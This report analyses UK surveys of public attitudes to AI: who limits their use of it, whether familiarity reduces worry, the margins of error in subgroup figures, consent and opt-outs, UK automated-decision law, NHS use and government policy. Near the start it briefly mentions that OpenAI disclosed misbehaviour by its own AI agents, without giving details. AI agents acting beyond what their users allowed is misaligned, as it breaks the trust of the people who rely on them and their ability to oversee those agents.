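Distrust of AI agents was widespread well before the King's survey. In December 2025 YouGov found that 72% of UK adults would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, and only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. ONS found in June that 32% would not trust AI to carry out any task. Customer service was the most trusted use, at 27%, and only 4% would trust AI with decisions in government.

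A person can act on this distrust by limiting what AI may do, without using it any less. She might let a chatbot draft an email but insist on sending it herself, or let it compare insurance policies but not buy one.

OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by its own agents after the King's interviews, so the incidents can't explain any of the answers, even if some took place earlier. Such news may have affected polls from the autumn, and could raise the share who limit their use if Deltapoll asks again. YouGov's result from the previous December is better evidence about opinion in June. It suggests that even before OpenAI's disclosures, most people wanted to approve an AI system's actions.

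## Who limits their use, and does familiarity reduce worry?

Gen Z are the generation most likely to use AI regularly and the most likely to limit their use. Stilgoe argues that technology companies are wrong to expect the people most familiar with a technology to like it most. He is right that many heavy users have doubts, but other UK data show that frequent users are much less worried about AI than people who never use it. A one-off survey can't show whether using AI changed their minds.

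### Results by generation

When King's College London announced the survey, it described the generations without giving percentages. Gen Z use AI more regularly than Millennials or Boomers and are very confident in their ability to use it. Millennials showed the least discomfort with AI, according to Roar News, while Boomers more often described themselves as angry and nervous. The release doesn't mention Gen X, born roughly from 1965 to 1980, who are about a quarter of UK adults.

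King's also wrote that Gen Z "feel AI has more risks than benefits". That could mean they are more worried than older people, or only that, like the sample as a whole, they tend to see more risk than benefit. Roar News quotes the full report as saying that "even for the youngest cohort, Gen Z, a majority are worried about risk". The word "even" suggests that older generations worry at least as much. If so, Gen Z stand out for limiting their use but not for seeing more risk.

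### How precise is a figure for one generation?

Adult members of Gen Z were aged 18 to 29 in June 2026. They are a little under a fifth of UK adults, so a representative sample of 2,055 people would include between 350 and 400 of them. If half of 350 Gen Z respondents said they limit their use, the margin of error would be about 5.2 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 55%.

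Comparing two generations is harder because both figures are uncertain. With 350 members of Gen Z and 500 Millennials, only a gap of nearly seven points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Weighting widens these margins. Good Morning America reported that a February Pew poll of Americans had margins of 1.6 points for all 5,119 adults and 2.2 points for the 2,605 who used chatbots. Those are about a sixth wider than the 1.4 and 1.9 points the simple formula gives. The same adjustment to the King's survey would give margins of about six points for Gen Z and eight for the gap between Gen Z and Millennials.

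One generation will always rank highest, even when there are no real differences between generations. Without the percentages and group sizes, "most likely to limit" could mean a 15-point lead or a two-point one.

### Is Gen Z really different?

In its June survey, ONS found a clear age divide on most questions about AI, but it falls at around 50, not between Gen Z and Millennials.

| Answer | 16 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 69 | 70 and over |
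|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them | 47% | 45% | 28% | 16% |
| Used AI for work or education in the past year | 63% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Had not knowingly used AI in the past year | 20% | 18% | 39% | 66% |
| AI could put their job at risk | 47% | 49% | 24% | 4% |
| AI could have no negative impact on their life | 5% | 5% | 7% | 14% |

ONS found no differences between age groups on the risk-benefit question of whether AI does more harm than good overall, although younger adults are far more likely to expect to gain from it personally. Many people aged 70 and over seem to feel that AI has little to do with them. In this group, 63% thought it could have no positive impact on their lives, and they were also the most likely to say it could have no negative one. Medicine is an exception, as 29% of people aged 70 and over would trust AI with diagnoses and treatment decisions, compared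 with 13% of those under 30.

One reason Gen Z are more likely than Boomers to limit their use of AI may be that more of them use it. If half the users in every age group limited their use, and no non-users said they did, the figures on use imply that 40% of people aged 16 to 29 would limit their use, along with 41% of those aged 30 to 49, about 30% of those aged 50 to 69 and 17% of those aged 70 and over. Young people would be more than twice as likely as the over-70s to limit their use, even though users in both groups were equally likely to do so.

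This doesn't explain why Gen Z would limit their use more than Millennials do, because the two groups use AI at almost the same rate. Students might account for some of the difference, since those whose universities ban AI from assessed essays have a reason to limit their use that most 40-year-olds lack. Distrust is another possible reason. In the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 survey, younger people more often named distrust of AI's output and ethical concerns as barriers to using it, while people over 55 more often said they weren't interested. People who distrust AI's answers may still use it, but carefully, whereas people with no interest in it have no use to limit. The gap between Gen Z and Millennials may also be small enough to be due to chance.

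Another poll, by YouGov, did find that young people were unusually hostile to generative AI. Among those aged 18 to 24, 55% said they would get rid of it if they could, compared with 42% of all British adults, and only 27% of the younger group would keep it, according to TechRadar. The question was about abolishing the technology for everyone, so a student might say yes because she is tired of competing with classmates who use it.

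### Sex and income

In the ONS survey, 42% of women and 34% of men said AI has more risks than benefits. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 3,510.

ONS found that men were just as likely as women to name each of AI's possible harms, but men were more likely to expect gains. They were more likely to say AI will benefit them (41% against 31% of women), and to think it could raise their income (10% against 4%) or improve their job prospects (11% against 7%). Women may therefore see more risk on balance mainly because they expect less benefit. They could also take the same harms more seriously than men do, but ONS didn't report how strongly people felt about each one.

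Differences in how much men and women use AI don't fully explain the gap in their views of it. The Tony Blair Institute used regression to hold age, income and AI use constant, and found that women were still 6% less likely than men to see AI as an opportunity for society. In the King's jobs survey, 30% of men and 18% of women thought AI was positive for humanity (Simperl, 2026, *More fear than hope*).

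People from higher-income backgrounds were the most likely to embrace AI in the King's survey, according to Roar News. This fits other UK research. The Tony Blair Institute found that recent growth in workers' confidence with AI had been concentrated among those on higher incomes. It also cites an Alan Turing Institute analysis in which people on low incomes saw less net benefit in AI, with other traits held constant. Better-paid people more often have desk jobs, where a chatbot is useful, and may feel better able to cope if AI changes their work.

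### Do the people who use AI most like it least?

Stilgoe's claim could mean that heavy users of AI have mixed feelings about it. It could also mean, more strongly, that they like it no more than other people do, in which case companies can't count on familiarity to win the public over.

The results King's announced better support the weaker version, because they compare generations rather than heavy and light users. Gen Z could include some people who use AI heavily and like it, and others who dislike it and limit their use. Gen Z as a whole would then show high use and a lot of limiting, even if few individuals did both. Deltapoll asked people about their use, so the researchers could compare frequent and occasional users directly, whatever their age.

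The Tony Blair Institute made that comparison in 2025. Among 1,868 working adults, 26% of those who used generative AI at least weekly in their work saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past year. Some of that 30-point gap could come from the kind of people who use AI, since young graduates in offices are both more likely to use it and more hopeful about it. The institute's regression allowed for age, sex, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, and weekly users were still 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society. (In a linear model like this one, such figures are usually percentage points.)

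Research on other groups shows a similar pattern. In the UK government tracker, digitally disengaged people were more concerned about AI's impact than the wider online population. The Tony Blair Institute cites an Alan Turing Institute survey of children in which 68% of those who used generative AI found it exciting, compared with 22% of those who didn't.

These results count against the stronger version of Stilgoe's claim. The Tony Blair Institute wants faster adoption, so it has an interest in finding that AI users are more optimistic, but a 30-point gap is too big to dismiss on those grounds.

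### Why can't a one-off survey settle it?

The institute calls the link between use and optimism "potentially circular", because people who already like AI may be more willing to use it.

A poll could produce almost exactly the institute's result even if using AI changed nobody's opinion. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who have never used AI, 40 see it as a risk and 60 don't. Over the next year, 12 of the 40 and 36 of the 60 start using it, and nobody changes their mind. A poll would then find that 12 of the 48 users (25%) see AI as a risk, compared with 28 of the 52 non-users (54%).

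If using AI then led six of the 36 hopeful users to see it as a risk, the pollster would find 18 worried users out of 48, or 38%, still well below the 54% among non-users. The survey would seem to show that familiarity reduces worry, even though using AI had increased it.

The same problem would affect the opposite conclusion if a pollster found that frequent users worried more, because the reason might be that many of them had no choice about using AI. Hale (2026) reports in *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* that students say they feel pressured to use it and that many would ban it if they could. Heavy use by such a student doesn't show whether she likes AI, and she may have disliked it from the start. Companies that count her as a satisfied customer would be making the mistake Stilgoe describes.

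### Sceptical users

The best UK support for Stilgoe comes from EY, an accounting and consulting firm that also advises companies on AI. *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 UK consumers, part of a 15-country study. EY reports that the heaviest users of AI are often the most sceptical, especially well-educated people in office jobs.

The two organisations seem to have measured different attitudes, although this appears to contradict the Tony Blair Institute's finding that graduates and white-collar workers were more positive than other people. EY makes the remark while discussing whether people trust companies (43% did) and governments (41%) to manage AI-related data. A lawyer who uses a chatbot every day may think AI is a great opportunity for society and still distrust the company that stores her conversations. Frequent use might even have made her more suspicious,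 because the company stores more of her conversations.

EY's press release doesn't give figures for frequent and occasional users, so readers can't judge the size of the difference. The firm concludes that familiarity brings higher expectations rather than reassurance. That is plausible, but EY compared different people at one time, so it didn't measure how people's views change as they become more familiar with AI.

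American research on Gen Z shows both patterns in the same data. Daily users can be keener on AI than their friends and still have serious doubts. In a 2026 Gallup study, young people's feelings about AI were closely linked to how much they used it, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Yet Gallup's report, quoted by the technology site Gizmodo, describes Gen Z, including daily users, as "neither wholly rejecting AI nor fully embracing it".

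### Changes over time

Young people may have become less favourable to AI quite recently. In EY's (2025) index of attitudes to AI, Gen Z had the highest score of any generation in the UK, 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for Boomers. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey that year, 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk, against 41% of those aged 65 to 74. A year later, ONS found no age gap on risk. The questions differ too much to prove a change, but a US survey series uses the same question each year.

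*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the share of Americans in each age group who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
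| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its whole sample. The margin is wider for each age group, but a 16-point rise among under-30s in two years is far too large to be chance. Their use of AI has also grown. The think tank Brookings reports that about half of American Gen Z respondents now use generative AI at least weekly. It also describes graduates booing speakers who praised AI at ceremonies this spring.

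The figures for older Americans make it doubtful that young Americans grew more concerned about AI because they became familiar with it. Concern among people over 65 rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2023, when few of them can have used a chatbot. Among those aged 50 to 64, it has fallen by 12 points since 2023, even though chatbots presumably spread through that group as well.

Worry about jobs is a strong alternative explanation for the rise among the young. McClain and Park found that 73% of under-30s expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup found that the share of Gen Z who feel angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, and that the oldest members were the angriest. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested to Axios that AI's effect on entry-level jobs may be responsible, and that people in mid-career feel less threatened. Mid-career workers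 may not feel less threatened in Britain, where people aged 30 to 49 were as likely as younger adults to tell ONS that AI could put their job at risk.

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. Pew is well placed to do this because it surveys a standing panel. It could check whether members who took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026 became more or less concerned than similar members who didn't. McClain and Park instead compare averages for each age group, and about a sixth of the people in the under-30 group in 2024 had turned 30 by 2026.

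An experiment would provide stronger evidence still. Researchers could recruit people who don't use AI, offer a random half of them a free account and some lessons, and ask everyone about AI's risks and benefits at the start and again six months later. The two halves should start out alike because they were split at random, so any later difference in worry would probably come from the offer. But the results might not apply to students or employees who have to use AI, since the volunteers could stop at any time.

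## Can people avoid AI, and what would a real choice require?

People in the UK can ignore chatbots, but they have little say over the AI that employers, banks and public bodies use. In the King's survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. UK law lets people challenge some automated decisions but gives them no general right to refuse AI.

The 70% combines people who say AI would be difficult to avoid with people who say it would be impossible, and King's hasn't published the split. Those who find it difficult might still manage by changing their search engine and turning off features on their phone. The figure also doesn't measure how many people want to avoid AI. In the King's jobs survey, 48% of the public said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI. If the two samples are comparable, at least 18% of adults would rather avoid AI and think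 they would struggle to, because 48% and 70% add up to 118%.

### Consent

Devlin and colleagues write that the difficulty of avoiding AI raises questions about how people can "meaningfully consent" to it. In the King's College London press release, Devlin argues that people need to be able to choose when organisations apply AI to them and how it interacts with them, and to opt out "where it matters". A bank could offer all three by letting a customer use its chatbot to check her balance but speak to a person when reporting a death, tell the chatbot not to draw on her past conversations, and have a member of staff handle a complaint from start to finish.

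The argument relies on the old idea that consent means little if a person could not have refused. If most people can't easily refuse AI, their use of it doesn't show consent, and companies can't treat rising use as proof of public approval. This holds even if the AI is harmless, just as a patient may refuse a harmless blood test.

One objection is that people live with many things they never individually agreed to, such as the software that schedules trains. Elected governments make some choices for everybody, and a separate opt-out from every system would be unworkable. Devlin allows for this with the phrase "where it matters", but she doesn't define it in the release. A sensible test might be how much a person stands to lose and whether they could go elsewhere. By that test, an opt-out matters far more for software that ranks patients for surgery than for film recommendations.

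### Friction

Asking for consent adds friction, and RAi UK argued that such pauses can prevent harm by leaving time for checks and deliberation. A GP who asks to use AI for note-taking adds perhaps 20 seconds to the appointment, but gives the patient a chance to say no. A designer who removes every pause will probably remove the request for consent too.

But friction can also do harm, often to people who can't wait. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of an AI system that cuts the time for assessing a benefit claim from eight weeks to three, with equal accuracy and greater fairness. A claimant with rent to pay would surely prefer that. Companies can also use friction to discourage choice, for instance by putting the off switch five menus deep.

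Overturn rates and review times can help test whether a particular check is worth keeping. Officers who read refused claims are catching mistakes if they overturn one in 20, but if they approve every refusal after four seconds, the check delays claimants without really protecting them.

### Where could people opt out?

The Tony Blair Institute distinguishes "active use" of AI, where people choose a tool, from "passive exposure", where organisations use AI on them. AI built into ordinary software and AI that an employer requires are both common, and fall somewhere between the two.

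| Situation | Example | What opting out would mean | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | Asking ChatGPT for a recipe | Not opening it | Developers may still train on what people post online |
| AI in ordinary software | A summary above search results | Turning it off or changing product | Other people's software still processes your messages |
| AI at work | A tool that drafts a call centre's replies | Doing the task another way, without penalty | The employer decides how staff work |
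| AI that helps others judge you | Automatic refusal of a loan | Having a person decide | Cost, and systems that fail if people can leave |

Chatbots are the easiest kind of AI to avoid, at least while there is another way to do the same thing. If a company closes its phone line and leaves only a chatbot, its customers lose that choice.

Many people never change their settings, so a built-in AI feature that is on by default will have many users who never chose it. Keeping it off until people turn it on would come closer to what Devlin wants. Even then, someone who keeps every AI feature in their email turned off can't stop a colleague's software from summarising the messages they send.

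An employee who refuses to use a required tool may risk her job. Asking staff for individual consent is therefore of limited use, since they may be afraid to say no. Unions and staff consultations can give workers more influence. Some uses probably need more negotiation than others. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, 40% of adults were comfortable with AI personalising training programmes, but only 17% with AI monitoring workers. It is also easier for an employer to let one person write her own emails without AI than to exempt her from software that sets everyone's shifts.

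People may not know there is anything to opt out of when an organisation uses AI to judge them. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications and a manager needs three minutes to read each one, or 50 hours in total. If 5% of applicants asked for a human reader, she would need two and a half hours, but if 60% did, she would need 30. She might also suspect that people who opted out were hiding something, so a fair opt-out would have to conceal who had used it.

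An individual opt-out makes no sense for some systems, such as a bank's fraud checks, because fraudsters would be the first to leave. For these systems, society has to decide whether they should exist at all. A Dutch court made such a decision in 2020, when it stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible benefit fraud. The Tony Blair Institute cites SyRI as a warning about lost trust, but the 26,000 false accusations it mentions came from a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits.

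### Rights over personal data

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main UK data protection law, applies whenever an organisation uses AI to process personal data. People can ask what data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. In some circumstances they can also have data erased or object to its use. Organisations must respect an objection to direct marketing, but they can override many other objections if they have strong enough reasons. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data, so a company can often run AI on a customer's records without asking for permission.

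The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as the UK's data protection regulator on 30 September 2026. According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), the new body has the same role and powers, and news coverage still calls it the ICO.

In October, the regulator announced that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The changes include clearer information and better ways for people to use their rights, according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. But the regulator believes that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can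 you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) describes one unsolved problem, which is how to remove a person's details from a model already trained on them. Even people who have never used a chatbot may therefore have a right that developers can't yet fully honour.

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) warns that advertisers' systems may combine what people type into chatbots with their other behaviour to infer things they never disclosed. People will find it hard to object to an inference if they don't know a company has made it. The regulator says that existing law already covers these systems and that people's choices must continue to shape how organisations use their information.

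### Rights over automated decisions

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR barred organisations from making important decisions about people entirely by machine unless a contract required the decision, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly agreed to it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February and isn't retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The government described the new rules as a "more permissive framework", according to the law firm Wiggin.

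The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out three conditions that must all hold before these rules apply:

- A system makes a decision about a person by evaluating their data. A payment terminal that rejects a type of card the shop has chosen not to accept doesn't count.
- The decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing a benefit, a loan or a job. A film recommendation usually doesn't.
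- No human is meaningfully involved in the decision.

If a bank's software refuses a woman's online loan application, Article 22C requires the bank to give her information about the decision and let her put her side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. She generally can't insist on a human decision from the start. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes the regulator's summary of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". This right helps most when people know that software made the decision and have the time and confidence to dispute it.

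Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation can base a fully automated decision on it only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law requires or permits the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. This is the closest the new rules come to the kind of choice Devlin describes, but an organisation that meets the other conditions doesn't need consent.

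The third condition is probably the hardest to police. If a bank employee properly reviews each case before the decision takes effect, the rules on automated decisions don't apply, even if software did nearly all the analysis. To prevent token reviews, the draft guidance requires reviewers to have the authority to change the outcome and the training to understand the system and the relevant facts. They must also consider every case, not just spot-check. The regulator also wants organisations to record what the reviewer did, but an applicant can't easily tell how long someone spent on her file.

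The law itself is in force, but the documents explaining it are not finished.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February |
| Guidance on automated decisions | Draft published on 31 March; final version still to come on 13 November |
| Code of practice on AI and automated decisions | Still to come on 13 November |

The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May, so the details could still change. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that regulations requiring the regulator to write the code came into force on 12 May.

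### AI in the NHS

Healthcare is a good test of Devlin's argument because the stakes are high and few patients can go elsewhere. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,093 UK adults, which the research firm Focaldata ran through an online panel from 24 to 30 March. RAi UK was again one of the organisations behind the study.

Respondents considered four possible uses of AI in the NHS: reading test results and suggesting diagnoses, checking X-rays and other images, listening to appointments and writing a summary, and deciding a patient's place in the queue for treatment. For each use, between 58% and 63% thought the NHS should tell patients in advance and let them opt out. Another 16% to 18% wanted notice without an opt-out, bringing the share who wanted patients told in advance to at least 74% for each use.

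Support for an opt-out varied by only five points, which is odd because a wrongly ordered queue could do far more harm than a clumsy summary. People may have been answering on principle, or some may have ticked the same answer four times. Women were seven to 11 points more likely than men to want an opt-out, according to King's Health Partners (2026), which helped to run the study and is a partnership of London hospitals and the university.

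Current practice falls well short of these wishes. For most AI tools used in direct care, the NHS must tell patients clearly if AI processes their personal data, but a notice on a website is enough. The report cites the Patients Association, a charity, which found that only 10% of patients say they were clearly informed when AI played a part in their care. The NHS generally doesn't have to offer an opt-out, just as it doesn't for digital X-rays. King's Health Partners makes an exception for tools that listen to appointments, whereas the report mentions only a duty to make sure patients know about the recording.

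The survey also asked whether AI tools used in patient care should have official approval, even if this slows their adoption. 76% of respondents said they should, while 17% preferred to let doctors choose unapproved tools. Even among NHS workers, only 27% wanted doctors to have that freedom. Approval protects patients who would never think to opt out, but it doesn't help someone who objects to a tool that works well.

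### Is low trust a barrier to remove?

The Tony Blair Institute has the opposite worry, that people will miss out on useful AI because they don't trust it. It compares AI to genetically modified crops, which remain rare in many countries because of public suspicion, despite their potential to reduce hunger. If AI can detect a cancer sooner, refusing it could harm a patient's health.

In the institute's survey, 38% of adults named distrust of AI's output as a barrier. They were 13% less likely than other adults to see AI as an opportunity for society, with age, income, sex and AI use held constant. The institute also cites an Ipsos survey in which 66% were comfortable with AI analysing traffic to reduce journey times, but only 10% with AI targeting political messages. It concludes that people judge AI by its purpose, and that government should begin with uses they already value.

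It recommends five things:

- Talk about specific benefits, such as an appointment nine days sooner, instead of economic growth.
- Test AI in real public services and publish the results, including failures.
- Give existing regulators more money and expertise, without passing one all-encompassing AI law.
- Train people from all backgrounds, with courses that employers and unions design together.
- Involve the public through events such as open days at places that use AI.

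The institute calls people's scepticism about AI "rational" where developers have promised more than they delivered, and it wants people to know how to appeal against decisions. Jakob Mökander, its director of science and technology policy, says in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) that AI should "work for them, not happen to them". Devlin seems to hold a similar view.

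They differ over what should happen when a well-informed person still says no. The institute's five main recommendations do not include a right to opt out. More training and better messages might persuade some people, but they don't help a patient who understands the tool and still wants a doctor to read her scan. The health survey gives another reason to doubt that using AI builds trust. In that survey, 88% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was more opposed to AI in clinical decisions, by 49% to 36%.

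Messages can also backfire if the product fails. The institute suggests that ministers celebrate British successes such as Babylon Health's partnerships with the NHS, but Babylon collapsed in 2023, two years before the paper came out. The institute also recommends publishing honest evaluations, which seems a much safer way to earn trust.

The institute's critics partly agree with it on regulation. The institute reports that more than 70% of adults said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, but it fears that strict rules would slow down useful products. In *Great (public) expectations*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, Parker (2025) goes further and argues for binding controls. She thinks that making sure AI is safe before companies sell it would help organisations to use it. The health survey suggests that most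 people would accept some delay, at least in medicine.

Even the technology trade body techUK has raised the problem of consent. It quotes a research participant who complained that nobody had asked people "how much we actually want AI in our lives".

### What is the government doing?

Government policy in late 2026 is to speed up the use of AI while protecting people from its dangers. In June, ministers launched a £200 million fund to help businesses learn about AI and adopt it (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026). The same month, the Cabinet Office published *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), which contains independent recommendations for faster adoption in key industries with a "pro-worker approach".

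October's announcements gave more weight to risk. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for the government, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, acknowledged people's anxiety about work and their children's future. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

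On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Devlin wants a different kind of control. Officials could fully control a system that assesses benefit claims while claimants have no control over it. Safety testing and help for workers could still ease many of the public's fears, but they wouldn't give anyone a way to refuse AI.

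### What can a survey settle?

The health survey shows that many people care whether the NHS uses AI and want to be able to opt out. Its margin of error is about two points, so even the lowest figure, 58%, is well above half.

The survey can't establish how much people value an opt-out, because the question didn't mention any downside to using one. Some of the 58% to 63% who wanted one might change their minds if opting out meant waiting two weeks longer for a result. Details like this changed other answers in the survey. When asked who would better predict which patients are at risk of a stroke, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI, but this fell to 45% when the doctor was at the end of a long and busy shift.

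People may also feel differently about AI once they encounter it. Among the 171 respondents who said that a GP or other professional had used a chatbot in their consultation, 54% were comfortable with it. Only 24% of the other respondents thought they would be comfortable. Experience may have reassured people, or doctors may have used chatbots mainly with patients who seemed happy about it.

Some policy questions don't depend on what the majority wants. If only 10% of people wanted a human to decide their benefit claims, they might still have a good case, because rights exist partly to protect people who are outnumbered. Even strong public support for official approval of medical AI can't show whether the approval process would catch a dangerous tool.

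People may want the option to refuse AI without intending to use it. The National Data Opt-Out already lets patients in England stop the NHS from using their confidential records for research and planning, but only about one in 20 had opted out by 2023. If a similar share refused AI in their care, the NHS could probably offer the choice quite cheaply. A few hospitals could offer it for a year and count how many patients refuse.
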